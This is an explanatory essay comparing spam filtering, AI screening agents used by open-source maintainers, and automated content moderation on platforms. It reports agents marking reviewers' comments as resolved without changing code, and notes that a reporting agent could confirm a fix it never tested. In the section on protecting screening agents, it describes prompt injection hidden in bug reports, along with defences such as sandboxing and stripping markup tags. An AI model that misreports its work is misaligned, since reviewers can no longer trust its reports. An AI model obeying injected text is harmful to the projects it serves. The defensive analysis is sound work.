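Better wording does help spam get past filters that read the text. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), AI-written emails in its data are more formal and contain fewer mistakes, and attackers seem to test different versions to see which ones get through and attract clicks. Spellings such as "V.ia.g.ra" were easy to produce but looked ridiculous. A language model can produce any number of well-written versions, so spammers no longer have to choose between fooling the filter and persuading the reader.

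AI also makes it easy to write to each person individually. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 participants in which a system searched the web for each person's email address and wrote a message based on what it found. People clicked on these messages almost three times as often as on generic ones. It made no difference whether a person or a model wrote the generic ones, so the gain came from the personal details rather than better prose.

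*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) estimates that automation can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. It also tests Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, as a filter. The model classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly and flagged no legitimate ones. That is encouraging, but a few hundred emails are too few to show whether false rejections are rare enough for a provider that handles billions.

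### Large providers and their rules

Votes and blacklists work best for a provider that sees a lot of mail. If a hundred people complain about a mailing, the provider can be fairly sure it is spam, but a small company's server may receive only one copy. Rao and Reiley report that the three largest webmail firms grew from 55% of the market to nearly 85%. Better filtering gave people a reason to leave small providers, though surely not the only one, and each new user gave the large providers more data to filter with.

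These companies are now big enough to set conditions for everybody who sends mail in bulk. Three standards let them check who is sending. SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, list the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature. DMARC ties these checks to the address the recipient sees, and lets the domain's owner say what should happen to mail that fails.

Since February 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends it 5,000 or more messages a day to authenticate them and make it easy to unsubscribe, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Under Google's *Email sender guidelines*, senders should also keep their reported spam rate below 0.30%, or fewer than 15 complaints per 5,000 messages. In November 2025, Gmail began to enforce the rules more strictly, including by rejecting some mail. Outlook.com has had similar authentication rules since May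 2025. According to Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, mail from large senders who fail the checks goes to the junk folder at first, and Microsoft may later reject such mail.

Authentication shows who sent a message but not whether anybody wants it. Spammers have responded by sending mail through widely trusted servers. For example, Kaspersky describes scammers who create a Google Form, write their message in its description and submit the form with the victim's email address. Google then sends the victim a genuine notification containing the scam, and most filters let it through. Others create an organisation on OpenAI's platform, use their scam text as its name and invite victims to join.

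The security company VIPRE found the same shift when it analysed 1.8 billion emails from the first quarter of 2026. Attackers are replacing newly registered domains with established platforms as detection improves, according to SecurityBrief UK's *VIPRE report says attackers shift to trusted services* (2026). A third of commercial spam came from compromised accounts, according to TechRadar's *Nearly two thirds of spam came from US-based infrastructure*. The owners of those accounts may then have their own mail blocked.

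Microsoft reports that on 1 June 2026, one sender used a script to email more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. The sender posed first as sales executives who needed customer data and then as company heads who wanted their salary paid into a new account. The messages went out through Amazon's email service and passed both SPF and DKIM. They only asked for a reply, so they contained no links or attachments for a filter to inspect. Each organisation had fewer than two recipients on average, so it would have been hard for any one of them to notice the mass mailing. Microsoft could see it because it protects so many of them.

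Shutting down a supplier can reduce the number of phishing emails sent, which filtering alone does not do. In March 2026, Microsoft disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that rented out phishing tools. Phishing emails linked to it fell from an average of 15.1 million a month in late 2025 to 1.2 million in June, and no service of similar size took its place. But Microsoft still detected 2.4 billion phishing emails in June, so even Tycoon2FA's late-2025 volume would have been less than 1% of that month's total.

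### How agent floods differ from spam

Most recipients do not want the mail spammers send, so a provider can block every message from a spammer without harming its users. Many agent submissions, however, are well meant, and some are valuable. In 2026, 58% of the reports curl received were useful. If curl had rejected 80% of its reports unread, as Yahoo did with its mail, it would have lost about two thirds of the useful ones, even if the rejected reports had included every useless one.

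The closest thing in email to a well-meant agent submission may be a newsletter, which only some recipients want. Google can count complaints about a newsletter instead of judging its quality. But a recipient can decide in a second or two whether an email is spam, while a maintainer may need hours to decide whether a report is correct. Few projects could collect enough such decisions from maintainers to train a filter the way a webmail company can.

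Records of past behaviour are also less useful against slop than against email spam. A server that sent spam yesterday will probably send more today, so blocking it saves work. But the typical sender of slop in Raskin and colleagues' sample sent only one such pull request, so once a project has identified the sender, there may be no more slop from them to block.

The average report to curl's bounty programme earned more than twenty million times as much as each email in the pharmacy campaign. People proposed charging postage for email, or requiring a small computation for each message, because spam earned so little per message that even a tiny expense might stop it. A charge that would ruin a spammer would not deter somebody who hopes for a bounty or wants a merged pull request to show an employer.

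The most important difference between spam and agent-generated submissions may be what the recipient gains when senders adapt to the filter. A spammer who disguises an advertisement as a letter from a friend still gives the recipient nothing useful. But a sender whose pull request has to pass a demanding set of tests may need to fix the bug to get through. If the screen only checks for a long description and a tidy layout, an agent can supply those without fixing anything.

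## How maintainers' screening agents work and what they achieve

Some projects now use screening agents that try to reproduce a reported bug or run the proposed code, which makes tidy writing much less useful to a careless sender. For example, the maintainers of Astro, a framework for building websites, automated bug reproduction first because reproducing a single bug could take them hours, according to Phillips in *How we built a software factory to drive Astro’s GitHub issue count*.

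### A bug report at Astro

A new report starts with the label "triage needed", and four agents work on it in turn. A reproduction agent downloads the reporter's example project and checks whether the bug occurs. A diagnosis agent adds logging to Astro's code to find the cause. A verification agent reads the tests, code comments and documentation to decide whether the behaviour is a bug or something the maintainers intended. A fix agent turns the example into tests that fail because of the bug, and then repairs the code.

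The system builds a preview release, a temporary version of Astro that includes the repair, and posts it on the issue with a summary, the full logs and installation instructions. The person who reported the issue tries the release in their own project. If they confirm it works, the system opens a pull request. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Cuts Astro Github Issues by 85% with AI Agents* (2026) mentions an issue from July 2026 that reached this stage. Fred Schott, who created Astro, told the newsletter Latent Space that all this happens before the maintainers even look.

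Asking the reporter to test the repair is a clever way to share the work. Only someone with a real problem has a project in which to try it. But if an agent filed the report, it could post a confirmation without testing anything.

Each agent starts afresh and learns what earlier agents found only from a shared file. Phillips explains that language models tend to force a solution even when there is no bug, and the separation is meant to counter that. A single agent that had already searched at length for a cause would probably be more likely to "fix" intended behaviour. The separation is imperfect, because a mistake in the shared file reaches every later agent. In Phillips's sample configuration, the verifying model is also an older version of the triage model, so the two may make some of the same mistakes.

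The agents also need rules for when to stop. Astro's *Triage* (2026), the instruction file they follow, tells them to give up on problems such as a server that won't start after two attempts, and to write a partial report with whatever they have.

Some failures revealed weaknesses in Astro itself. The agents kept changing one condition in the code that updates a running page when a developer edits it. Each time, the change fixed the reported bug but broke something else that no test covered. The agents stopped changing the condition once the maintainers added a comment explaining it. A reporter trying the preview could easily have missed the new bug, because they would be testing it on only one project.

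### A feature request at Vercel

A feature request has no bug to reproduce, so Vercel's agents check whether the feature is missing. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes a request of 24 July 2026 from a user who wanted to exclude chosen websites from OpenAI's web search. A classification agent labelled it as a feature and posted its reasons. An analysis agent wrote a short program that looked for the option, and the program's failure confirmed that the AI SDK lacked it. The analysis agent then wrote a specification and checked that the feature would suit the SDK's design without breaking existing programs.

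An implementation agent wrote the code, ran a real search to check that it blocked Wikipedia, and opened a pull request with this test as evidence. A review agent rated the risk of side effects as low and approved the change. Lars Grammel, a Vercel engineer, then read the evidence and the code and merged it. The agents also adapted the feature for two older versions of the SDK. One adaptation conflicted with the older code, and an agent pushed a fix seventeen minutes later.

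Vercel uses a separate agent for each task mainly because Grammel and Dodds decided that a single agent with instructions for every step would be harder to maintain and debug. The team can test each agent alone and find out which step went wrong. If an agent produces bad work, the team improves its instructions or adds the case to its tests.

Each agent also has its own track record. In a video that Latent Space quotes, Grammel says the team comes to trust a particular agent and prompt once that combination has a history of fixing one kind of bug. A maintainer can then decide how closely to read its work. Nobody at Vercel has such a history for the agent behind a stranger's pull request.

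The team also matches its effort to the risk. It glances at corrections to documentation but thoroughly reviews a new feature that other programs will depend on. The agents' evidence is meant to help the reviewer tell these cases apart.

### Fewer open issues

Astro's maintainers reduced the project's open issues from more than 200 to about 30 over several months, and they expected to reach zero a month later. According to Phillips, they did not do this by closing old reports unread.

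Vercel's figures are more detailed but less dramatic. Its agents wrote 25–35% of the pull requests that the team merged each week and closed more than 75% of the issues closed in July 2026. Yet open issues fell by only 17%, from 1,022 in late June to 844 in early August. More than 100 new issues arrive every month, so people and agents together probably closed about 300 in that time. If the backlog kept shrinking at the same rate, it would take around six months to clear.

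The agents' share of closures doesn't show how many issues would have stayed open without them, since some of the work may have moved from people to agents. Grammel and Dodds also give no later figure for the backlog of almost 800 pull requests that helped prompt the project. The clearest sign of extra output is in the older versions of the SDK. The team used to skip much of the work of adapting changes for those versions, but agents now write more than half of the pull requests merged into one of them.

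Neither project has a comparison group, so the results may partly reflect improvements in models over the same months or the unusual attention maintainers were paying to their backlogs. The companies also have a commercial interest in such systems. Vercel's account ends by inviting readers to deploy a similar one, and Astro's appears on the blog of Cloudflare, whose services can run such agents. A project could learn more by randomly assigning half of its new issues to the agents, then comparing how long each half takes to resolve and how many of the repairs later cause problems.

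The number of closed issues also doesn't measure false rejections. After closing 1,459 issues, the maintainers of Next.js, another Vercel project, looked for some of these by letting people who had opened or commented on an issue have it reopened within 14 days if they gave a reason. According to Next.js' *How we closed 1500 GitHub issues* (2026), only three were open again on 4 September 2026. That is reassuring, but three is a minimum for the number of false rejections, because somebody who reported a bug two years earlier may have given up on it or missed the notice.

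### Predicting which pull requests will be costly

Reproducing a bug or building a feature takes a lot of computing, so it would help to predict which submissions will take up most of a maintainer's time. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, trained a model on 33,707 pull requests from the AIDev collection to predict which ones would be high-effort, defined as the top 20% by total reviews and comments. The model, a large set of decision trees, uses only what is known at submission, such as the number of lines changed, the types of file and the length of the description.

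The model learned from earlier pull requests and reached an AUC of 0.96 on later ones. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model scores a random high-effort pull request above a random one that takes less effort. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

Dao and colleagues also report that if maintainers set aside the 20% of pull requests with the highest predicted effort, that group will contain 69% of the high-effort ones. If 200 of 1,000 pull requests were high-effort, the 200 with the highest scores would include 138 of them, compared with about 40 in a random selection of 200. The other 62 pull requests in that group would be false alarms, and 62 high-effort ones would be missed.

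Most of this success comes from size, since ranking later pull requests by the number of changed lines alone gives an AUC of 0.93. In projects the model had not seen, its AUC fell to about 0.83, but size alone gave only 0.65, so the model's other inputs help there.

A model with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms. Among pull requests that changed fewer than 51 lines, the model's AUC was again 0.96, but only 3.5% of the fifth it ranked highest were high-effort cases, because such cases are very rare in that group. Among pull requests that changed 124 to 324 lines, half of the top-ranked fifth were high-effort cases.

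The bigger problem for a maintainer facing a flood is that the model predicts discussion, which is a poor measure of quality. A valuable rewrite may attract dozens of comments, while junk closed without comment counts as low-effort to review. Most of the slop that Raskin and colleagues collected resembles the junk. The typical pull request in their sample changed 37 lines and drew one comment, and the ones maintainers rejected typically closed within about six hours. The model would probably let most of these pull requests through. It also missed some small pull requests that looked safe but stalled when the agent could not deal with a reviewer's subjective feedback.

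The data are not ideal for studying submissions from strangers either. More than a quarter of the pull requests were merged within a minute, presumably because many came from the maintainers' own agents. All the pull requests date from August 2025 or earlier, when agents were much weaker.

Dao and colleagues recommend flagging large pull requests and quickly rejecting complex ones that lack a plan. But a sender can split a large change into several small ones, and their check for a plan searches for words such as "plan:" or "steps:", which any sender's agent could add. They worry that a size limit would be unfair to necessary rewrites and suggest exceptions for pull requests linked to an issue. Those exceptions would cover much of the slop, since two thirds of the slop in Raskin and colleagues' sample was linked to an issue.

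### What a machine can check

Most projects in that sample still relied on people. Bots alone flagged 1.7% of the 1,786 pull requests marked as slop, and flagged another 0.4% together with a maintainer. Of the marked pull requests that were closed, bots closed 5.9%, or 10.2% excluding Click and Transformers, the two projects with the most slop.

Few of these bots were screening agents like Astro's or Vercel's. Bots flagged or closed 119 pull requests. GitHub Actions, which runs whatever scripts a project has set up, accounted for 83 of them, a triage bot from the Electron project for 34, and CodeRabbit, an AI code reviewer, for two.

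Raskin and colleagues also recorded why maintainers and bots rejected pull requests. They suggest that software could partly check for failed builds, missing evidence of testing, work on an issue that belongs to someone else, and breaches of project rules. The same seems true of duplicates, issues already fixed, and suspicious accounts. The table covers the most common reasons, and one pull request can have several.

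| Stated reason | Given by maintainers | Given by bots | Can a machine check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks contribution guidelines | 88 | 79 | Mostly |
| Sender's account or history | 82 | 12 | Mostly |
| Duplicates another pull request | 76 | 0 | Mostly |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 10 | Mostly |
| Build fails | 42 | 0 | Yes |
| Issue already fixed | 18 | 0 | Mostly |
| Issue belongs to somebody else | 15 | 1 | Yes |
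| Breaks the project's AI policy | 141 | 0 | Sometimes |
| Changes make no sense | 122 | 0 | Needs judgement |
| Looks AI-generated | 117 | 54 | Needs judgement |
| Pointless change | 92 | 0 | Needs judgement |
| Does not fix the problem | 64 | 0 | Needs judgement |
| Inconsistent changes | 49 | 0 | Needs judgement |
| Speculative change | 46 | 0 | Needs judgement |
| Poor quality | 36 | 4 | Needs judgement |
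| No reason given | 439 | 0 | Unknown |

Maintainers gave the reasons that need judgement 526 times and the reasons that a machine can mostly check 388 times. A good screen for the checkable reasons would save real work, but much of the slop would still need review by a person or agent who understands the project.

Breaches of an AI policy are hard to classify. A script can check whether a sender has ticked a disclosure box, but it cannot determine whether a sender who left it empty used AI. Only 13.9% of the pull requests included a disclosure of AI use at the start. Some projects allow AI-written code but want a person to write the description, which is even harder to verify.

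Bots sometimes rejected work because it looked AI-generated, using criteria that Raskin and colleagues call unclear. The bot in one project, Refined GitHub, asks senders who are human and have tested their change to add a screenshot or video. It therefore asks for evidence instead of relying on a vague suspicion, but an agent that can run a browser can also take a screenshot.

The 439 cases without a reason are a problem for teaching an agent from past decisions. Most came from Click and Transformers. Raskin and colleagues suspect that maintainers grew too tired to explain after handling repeated slop requests, but the projects may also have had a policy of not replying.

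The sample also misses some automatic rejections. If a script closes a pull request because its tests fail, nobody needs to mark it as slop, so the true share of automatic rejections is probably higher than 5.9%. Some pull requests also disappear, as seven did after Raskin and colleagues collected them but before they read them.

The sample is also poorly suited to measuring a screen's mistakes. Slop that gets past both the screen and the maintainers gets no label, so the sample mostly lacks false passes. Senders protested in only 4.1% of cases, but some with good submissions may have left without arguing.

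### Who pays for the tests

AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, has senders do much of the testing. Nicholas Tindle, its founding AI engineer, describes the method in GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*. Every pull request must include a test plan, and the wording of the form prompts the sender's agent to load instructions from AutoGPT's files. The agent follows them to start the application and try out the change. If too little of the code has tests, the project's automatic checks block the merge, and the agent usually writes more tests.

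Tindle likes the economics, which he describes as "somebody else paying for your compute." AutoGPT now almost never receives pull requests that don't work, but it does receive ones that don't fit its plans. Senders' agents can now pass automated checks, but maintainers still have to judge whether they want the changes.

Some agents marked reviewers' comments as resolved without changing the code, so AutoGPT now tells agents to reply with a link to the exact change that fixed each problem. Reviewers can check a link more easily than a bare claim that the problem is fixed.

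AutoGPT also has its own test system, which copies the proposed change, starts eight agents with different jobs, runs the whole application and uploads screenshots. The maintainers are happy with the results, but the system costs so much that they use it only on very small or very large pull requests. Tindle does not give a price.

Two companies publish prices for reviews by several agents. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that reviews code from the company's own staff. The system completed 131,246 reviews in thirty days at an average of $1.19 each. A change of ten lines or fewer usually gets two agents and costs about 20 cents to review, while one of up to 100 lines usually gets four and costs about 67 cents. Larger changes, and any that touch security, get at least seven agents and cost $1.68 on average. The typical piece of work goes through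 2.7 reviews as its author revises it, which cost just over $3 in total.

Cloudflare began with a single model and a general prompt, which produced vague suggestions and reported errors that did not exist. It now uses specialised agents, each with a list of what to look for and what to ignore. They still struggle to tell whether a change takes the software in the right direction or will break another system that depends on the software.

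Anthropic's *Code Review* reports that the company's service costs $15 to $25 per review on average, depending on the size of the change and how many suspected problems the agents have to verify. The two services review different code in different ways, so the difference in cost does not show that either is better value.

Contrast Security estimated that half an hour of an engineer's time costs $36. At that rate, a $20 review pays for itself if it saves 17 minutes, and a review at Cloudflare's average of $1.19 needs to save only one. Volunteers may see it differently, because they aren't paid for the time they save and someone still has to pay for the agents. Reviewing DataFusion's 500 open pull requests once would cost about $600 at Cloudflare's average and $10,000 at $20 each.

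If every submission automatically starts an expensive review, senders can also run up the receiver's bill. Anthropic prevents this for pull requests from forks, the separate copies of a project in which strangers usually work, by reviewing them only when someone with permission to change the project asks. A maintainer can run cheap checks on every submission and decide which ones should get the expensive review.

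Screening agents can also take up maintainers' attention. AutoGPT had an agent that read every failed test run and posted a comment about it. Tests failed often, and the comments soon became a nuisance, so the team switched the agent off.

### Protecting a screening agent

A screening agent reads text from strangers and often runs their code. A bug report might contain instructions meant for the agent (prompt injection), and a proposed change might be malicious. Grammel and Dodds therefore treat every issue, pull request, comment and link as untrusted. They added protections when they built the agent that reproduces bugs, because it was the first to run code based on material they did not control.

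Each of Vercel's agents works in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the rest of the system, and receives only the passwords and keys its task requires. Limits on what the agent can reach over the network make it harder for an attacker to get those keys out. A stranger's text can still influence what an agent proposes, so these defences mainly contain the damage.

Other projects limit what their agents may change. Apache's CloudStack, software for running cloud services, lets its issue-triage agent read code and issues but not alter them. Astro's system uses one access key for reading and another for writing, and its designers try to separate the agents' reasoning from the actions they may take. An attacker who compromises an agent that can only read can do far less than one who compromises an agent that can publish a release.

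Cloudflare also deletes certain markup tags from senders' descriptions, because its agents' prompts use those tags to separate the description from the instructions. This stops a sender from using the tags to pass text off as instructions, but a misleading description without tags could still fool an agent.

When AutoGPT's team checked which applications could access its GitHub account, it found that every tool it had tried and dropped still had access. Tindle advises other maintainers to check their own accounts.

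At Vercel, a team member must approve every change before it enters the SDK. Anthropic's service can report problems but does not approve or block pull requests. Human approval is a strong safeguard only while the human reads the code, and people are less likely to read it once they get used to relying on the machine's approval.

### Taking the problem and leaving the code

A project can avoid much of this work by refusing strangers' code. Flue, a framework for building agents that grew out of Astro's triage system, automatically closes every pull request from outside. Proposed fixes and bug reports become issues, and feature requests become discussions. The maintainers decide what to work on from these, with help from language models. Their own agents then research, design and write the change, and give it a first review.

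The drawing tool tldraw has a similar policy. In *Stay away from my trash*, its founder Steve Ruiz asks why he would want somebody else to write the code if writing it is the easy part. An issue can show just as well as a patch that a real user has a problem, which is what de Icaza values in outsiders' patches.

Tindle would rather let outsiders spend their own money on AutoGPT's code, while Flue discards outsiders' code and pays to write its own. Which is cheaper depends on how hard it is to check a stranger's change. If a project has good automatic tests, using the stranger's work may save money. If a maintainer would have to work out what the stranger's agent was trying to do, starting again with an agent whose instructions and record the maintainer knows may be quicker.

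Maintainers who refuse code can still be flooded with issues and discussion posts, which agents can produce as easily as pull requests. Someone has to decide whether each issue describes a real problem and whether it is worth solving. curl received far more reports than it could handle, even though none came with a patch.

Newcomers also lose a way to join the project. Maintainers used to review pull requests partly to teach contributors and to find people who might take over some of the work. Schott admitted to Latent Space that a project that keeps narrowing the circle of people who work on it has a problem when they go on holiday. Flue's maintainers may get to know promising newcomers through its discussions, but they will learn less about who can look after the code than they would from reviewing pull requests.

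## Automated content moderation, its errors and its appeals

Flue can turn away strangers' work, but a social network or a music service has little to offer without it. These platforms receive far more material than their staff could review, so they have relied on software to moderate it for years. They also publish counts of how often people challenged a decision and won, which open-source projects mostly lack.

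### From a score to an action

A platform typically has a classifier for each of its rules. The classifier scores every new post between 0 and 1, with higher scores for posts that look more like earlier ones that broke the rule. The platform sets thresholds that determine what it does at each score. For example, it might remove a post automatically above 0.97, send it to a human reviewer between 0.8 and 0.97, label it or show it to fewer people between 0.6 and 0.8, and leave it alone below 0.6.

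Removal needs the highest score because a mistaken removal does the most harm. By the rule for spam filters, a platform that considers a false rejection 19 times as bad as a false pass should remove a post only if it is more than 95% likely to break the rules. If a wrong label is no worse than a missing one, a 50% likelihood is enough to add a label. These thresholds work only if the scores match real probabilities, which can change when senders change what they post. Human review costs the most per post, so it makes sense to save it for scores in the middle, where a person is most likely to change the outcome.

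Showing a post to fewer people is a compromise. Kevin Rose, founder of the link-sharing site Digg, gave an example in Fortune's *Fresh off his bid to aquire TikTok, Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian* (2025). Someone who swears heavily in a meditation group could still post, but "only 2% of the audience" would see it. Rose thought outright bans were easy to get around. A sender who isn't told that their post reaches nobody may also take longer to notice and try again.

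A "shadow ban" hides a user's posts without removing them. Honest senders, like dishonest ones, may not notice the ban, and then they cannot appeal. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) therefore obliges platforms to tell users about such decisions and explain them. Users can challenge a shadow ban just as they can challenge a deletion.

Maintainers have no real equivalent to publishing a post but showing it to only 2% of the audience, because a pull request is either merged or not. The closest they can come is to put it at the bottom of the queue.

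### What a 1% error rate means

TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, or about 0.5% of uploads, according to BOL News' *TikTok updates users on policy enforcement in Q4 2025 results*. That implies roughly 380 million uploads a day.

All the figures in this example are invented except the number of uploads. Suppose a platform of this size has a classifier that removes posts without human review, and that 0.5% of uploads, or 1.9 million a day, break the rules. One in ten people appeal when the classifier wrongly removes their post, and one in a hundred appeal when it rightly does. The platform has 500 people reviewing appeals. If each works seven hours a day and spends five minutes on each appeal, together they can review 42,000 a day.

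| Threshold for removal | Bad posts removed | Good posts removed | False passes a day | False rejections a day | Appeals a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 95,000 | 3,781,000 | 396,000 |
| Middle | 85% | 0.1% | 285,000 | 378,000 | 54,000 |
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 760,000 | 38,000 | 15,000 |

At the low threshold, a classifier that wrongly removes only 1% of good posts still removes two good posts for every bad one. The backlog of appeals grows by 354,000 a day. To keep up, the platform would need about 4,700 people working only on appeals. TikTok has 3,738 moderators for the whole EU (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*).

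At the middle threshold, the staff still fall behind by 12,000 appeals a day. They can keep up at the high threshold, but only because the platform leaves up 760,000 bad posts a day. A platform that promises to hear every appeal must therefore set its threshold based partly on how many reviewers it employs.

TikTok's real classifiers must wrongly remove far less than 1% of good posts, since the company removes only 0.5% of all uploads. If 1% of its removals were mistakes, that would be about 19,000 mistakes a day. Platforms often publish error rates as a share of removals. At TikTok's removal rate, a 1% error rate measured this way means two hundred times fewer mistakes than wrongly removing 1% of good posts.

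### How much machines decide

Platforms in the EU must file an explanation of each moderation decision in a public database. According to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, 367 platforms filed 3.8 billion explanations over 180 days of 2026, or about 21 million a day, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated.

That percentage is weak evidence about social media because a few marketplaces dominate the records, according to a separate monthly breakdown of them that is also titled *DSA Transparency Database*. Google Shopping alone can remove hundreds of millions of product listings in a month.

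TikTok relies much more on machines. It removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and Drecksler reports that 94.1% of those removals had no human review. The company had cut its moderators for the region by 41% since October 2024.

According to Social Media Today, TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct". If that rate also held for the first half of 2026, about 2.3 million automated removals were mistakes, or 13,000 a day. The figure is most informative if staff rechecked a random sample. If TikTok counted a removal as correct whenever nobody overturned it, the true error rate would be higher.

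TikTok's worldwide figures give some reason to doubt the error rate it reported for Europe. The company reinstated 8.4 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. That is 4.8% of the number it removed, which is twice the European error rate. The two percentages cover different regions and periods, and the worldwide one includes removals by people. Still, reinstatements should normally be fewer than errors, because many people never appeal.

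### What reversals leave out

Users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems in the first two years of the DSA, and the platforms reversed almost 50 million of them (30%), according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The people who appeal are not a random sample, so the error rate across all decisions may differ from 30%.

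Imagine a platform that removes a million posts, receives 10,000 appeals and reverses 3,000. Assume that it decides every appeal correctly. The number of mistakes then depends on how much likelier people are to appeal when the platform has wronged them:

| Wronged users are ... | Wrong removals | Share of all removals | Mistakes never corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| as likely to appeal as others | 300,000 | 30% | 297,000 |
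| 10 times as likely | 41,000 | 4.1% | 38,000 |
| 50 times as likely | 8,500 | 0.85% | 5,500 |

The reversal rate is 30% in every row. It could also fall while moderation got worse, for example if a platform made its appeal form so hard to find that only the most persistent users reached it. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging decisions does not comply with the DSA, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

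Users who lose an appeal, or who skip the platform's own system, can go to an independent body. In the first half of 2025, such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that one such body, the Appeals Centre Europe, found platforms wrong in more than 1,700 cases and described striking, recurring problems. These disputes can reveal faults but not how common the faults are, because there are only a few thousand and they come from unusually persistent people.

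Independent reviewers also depend on the platforms for evidence. The Appeals Centre Europe says that in most disputes over suspended accounts, platforms are unable or unwilling to hand over the content that led to the suspension. Without that content, the Centre cannot check whether the user broke the rules.

False passes are even harder to count. People report something a platform left up only if they see it and care enough to complain, so spam that everybody ignores is missing from the figures.

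Since early 2026, platforms have had to use a common format to report their use of automated tools and the outcomes of internal appeals, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. This makes platforms easier to compare, but it doesn't reveal errors that nobody appealed. Reviewing a random sample of removals would be a better way to measure errors. If about 3% of removals are wrong, careful review of 1,200 of them would measure the error rate to within about one percentage point. A similar check on posts left up would need a much larger sample, because so few of them should have been removed.

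### Labels instead of removal at Deezer

The music-streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of new uploads on peak days. They account for only 1–3% of listening, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

Deezer's detector looks for traces, usually inaudible to people, that music generators leave in the sound. When it finds them, Deezer labels the album as AI-generated and keeps its tracks out of automatic recommendations and editorial playlists. Listeners can still search for the music and play it. By the end of 2026, Deezer plans to add a switch that hides such music from search.

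Deezer's detector misses about two in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones, according to the company's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). On a day with 90,000 uploads of each kind, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag at most nine human ones. These error rates are very low, but Deezer sells the detector, and a new generator could leave traces that the detector was not trained to recognise.

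The low share of listening is weak evidence that hardly anyone wants AI music. Deezer attributes it to excluding AI tracks from recommendations. New uploads also compete with decades of older music, so even new human artists would have a much smaller share of listening than of uploads. In a survey Deezer commissioned, 97% of people could not tell AI songs from a human one. The detector only identifies whether a track is AI-generated and does not assess its quality.

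Most of the senders may not be looking for listeners. Up to 85% of streams of AI tracks on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent, which typically means that bots played the music to collect royalties. According to the law firm Venable (2026), a North Carolina musician pleaded guilty to a scheme in which bot accounts streamed hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times for more than $8 million in royalties. Using so many songs probably helped hide the fraud, because a billion plays spread over 200,000 songs is 5,000 each, which looks far less suspicious than a billion plays of one song by an unknown artist.

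Exclusion from recommendations does little to stop such a sender, who generates the streams as well as the music. Withholding royalties has more effect. Deezer pays nothing for streams it identifies as fraudulent, which reduces *R* in the sender's condition. Uploads have still kept rising, perhaps because enough fraud succeeds, or because the same tracks earn money on other services and sending them to Deezer too costs almost nothing.

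In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would go beyond labelling AI tracks and take down those used for fraud or unplayed for six months. The six-month rule makes labelling errors more serious. Deezer doesn't recommend albums it labels as AI, so a human musician's mislabelled album is more likely to go unplayed and be taken down.

Most of Deezer's approach would not help a maintainer. Deezer can store a song without anyone there having to listen to it, but a maintainer who leaves a security report unread could miss a flaw that attackers are already using.

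### Wikipedia's bot and its volunteers

Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit its articles, and volunteers remove the vandalism. Since 2010 a bot called ClueBot NG has done part of this work on the English edition. It scores each new edit and reverts those above a threshold.

The bot's operators chose the threshold by deciding how many good edits they would let it wrongly revert. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they said, it caught about 55% of vandalism. They later settled on 0.1%, where it caught about 40%. If 5,000 of 100,000 edits are vandalism, the 0.1% setting misses 750 more bad edits than the 1% setting, but it wrongly reverts 95 good ones instead of 950.

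People can catch much of what the bot leaves, and they can use a far lower threshold because they check each edit before acting on it. Wikimedia's *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"* reports that, with another model that scores edits to the English Wikipedia, volunteers who check only edits scoring above 0.148 can skip 74% of all edits and still see 91% of the damaging ones. A maintainer could likewise use a screening agent with a very high threshold for closing pull requests automatically and a low one for deciding which to read with suspicion.

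A wrong revert on Wikipedia is also easy to undo, because the site keeps every version of a page and any editor can restore an earlier one. Even so, one editor in the discussion at *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010) called it discouraging for people to feel like a machine's prey and then face a difficult appeal. Others replied that some false positives were inevitable and that the rate at the time, 0.25%, was acceptable.

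Fluent AI-written articles are a different problem, since a vandalism detector probably classifies them as good work. In the summer of 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia agreed to let administrators delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it showed clear signs that a language model had written it and nobody had checked it. The signs include remarks addressed to the person who gave the prompt and references to nonexistent publications.

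This Wikipedia rule applies to stray remarks and fake references, not to prose that merely sounds artificial. A sender can evade it by deleting the remarks and making sure that the references are real. Deleting the remarks takes seconds and doesn't improve the submission, but Wikipedia wants its contributors to check their references.

### Did bots close Digg?

Digg had no such body of experienced volunteers when it reopened. Rose and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian bought the site in 2025 and opened it to the public in January 2026. It went offline two months later, according to 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*.

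Digg users post links and vote on them, and the votes decide what others see. In *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that spammers noticed within hours that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, so a link there could raise a website in Google's search results even if no Digg user clicked on it. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside suppliers, but it could no longer trust that votes and comments were real.

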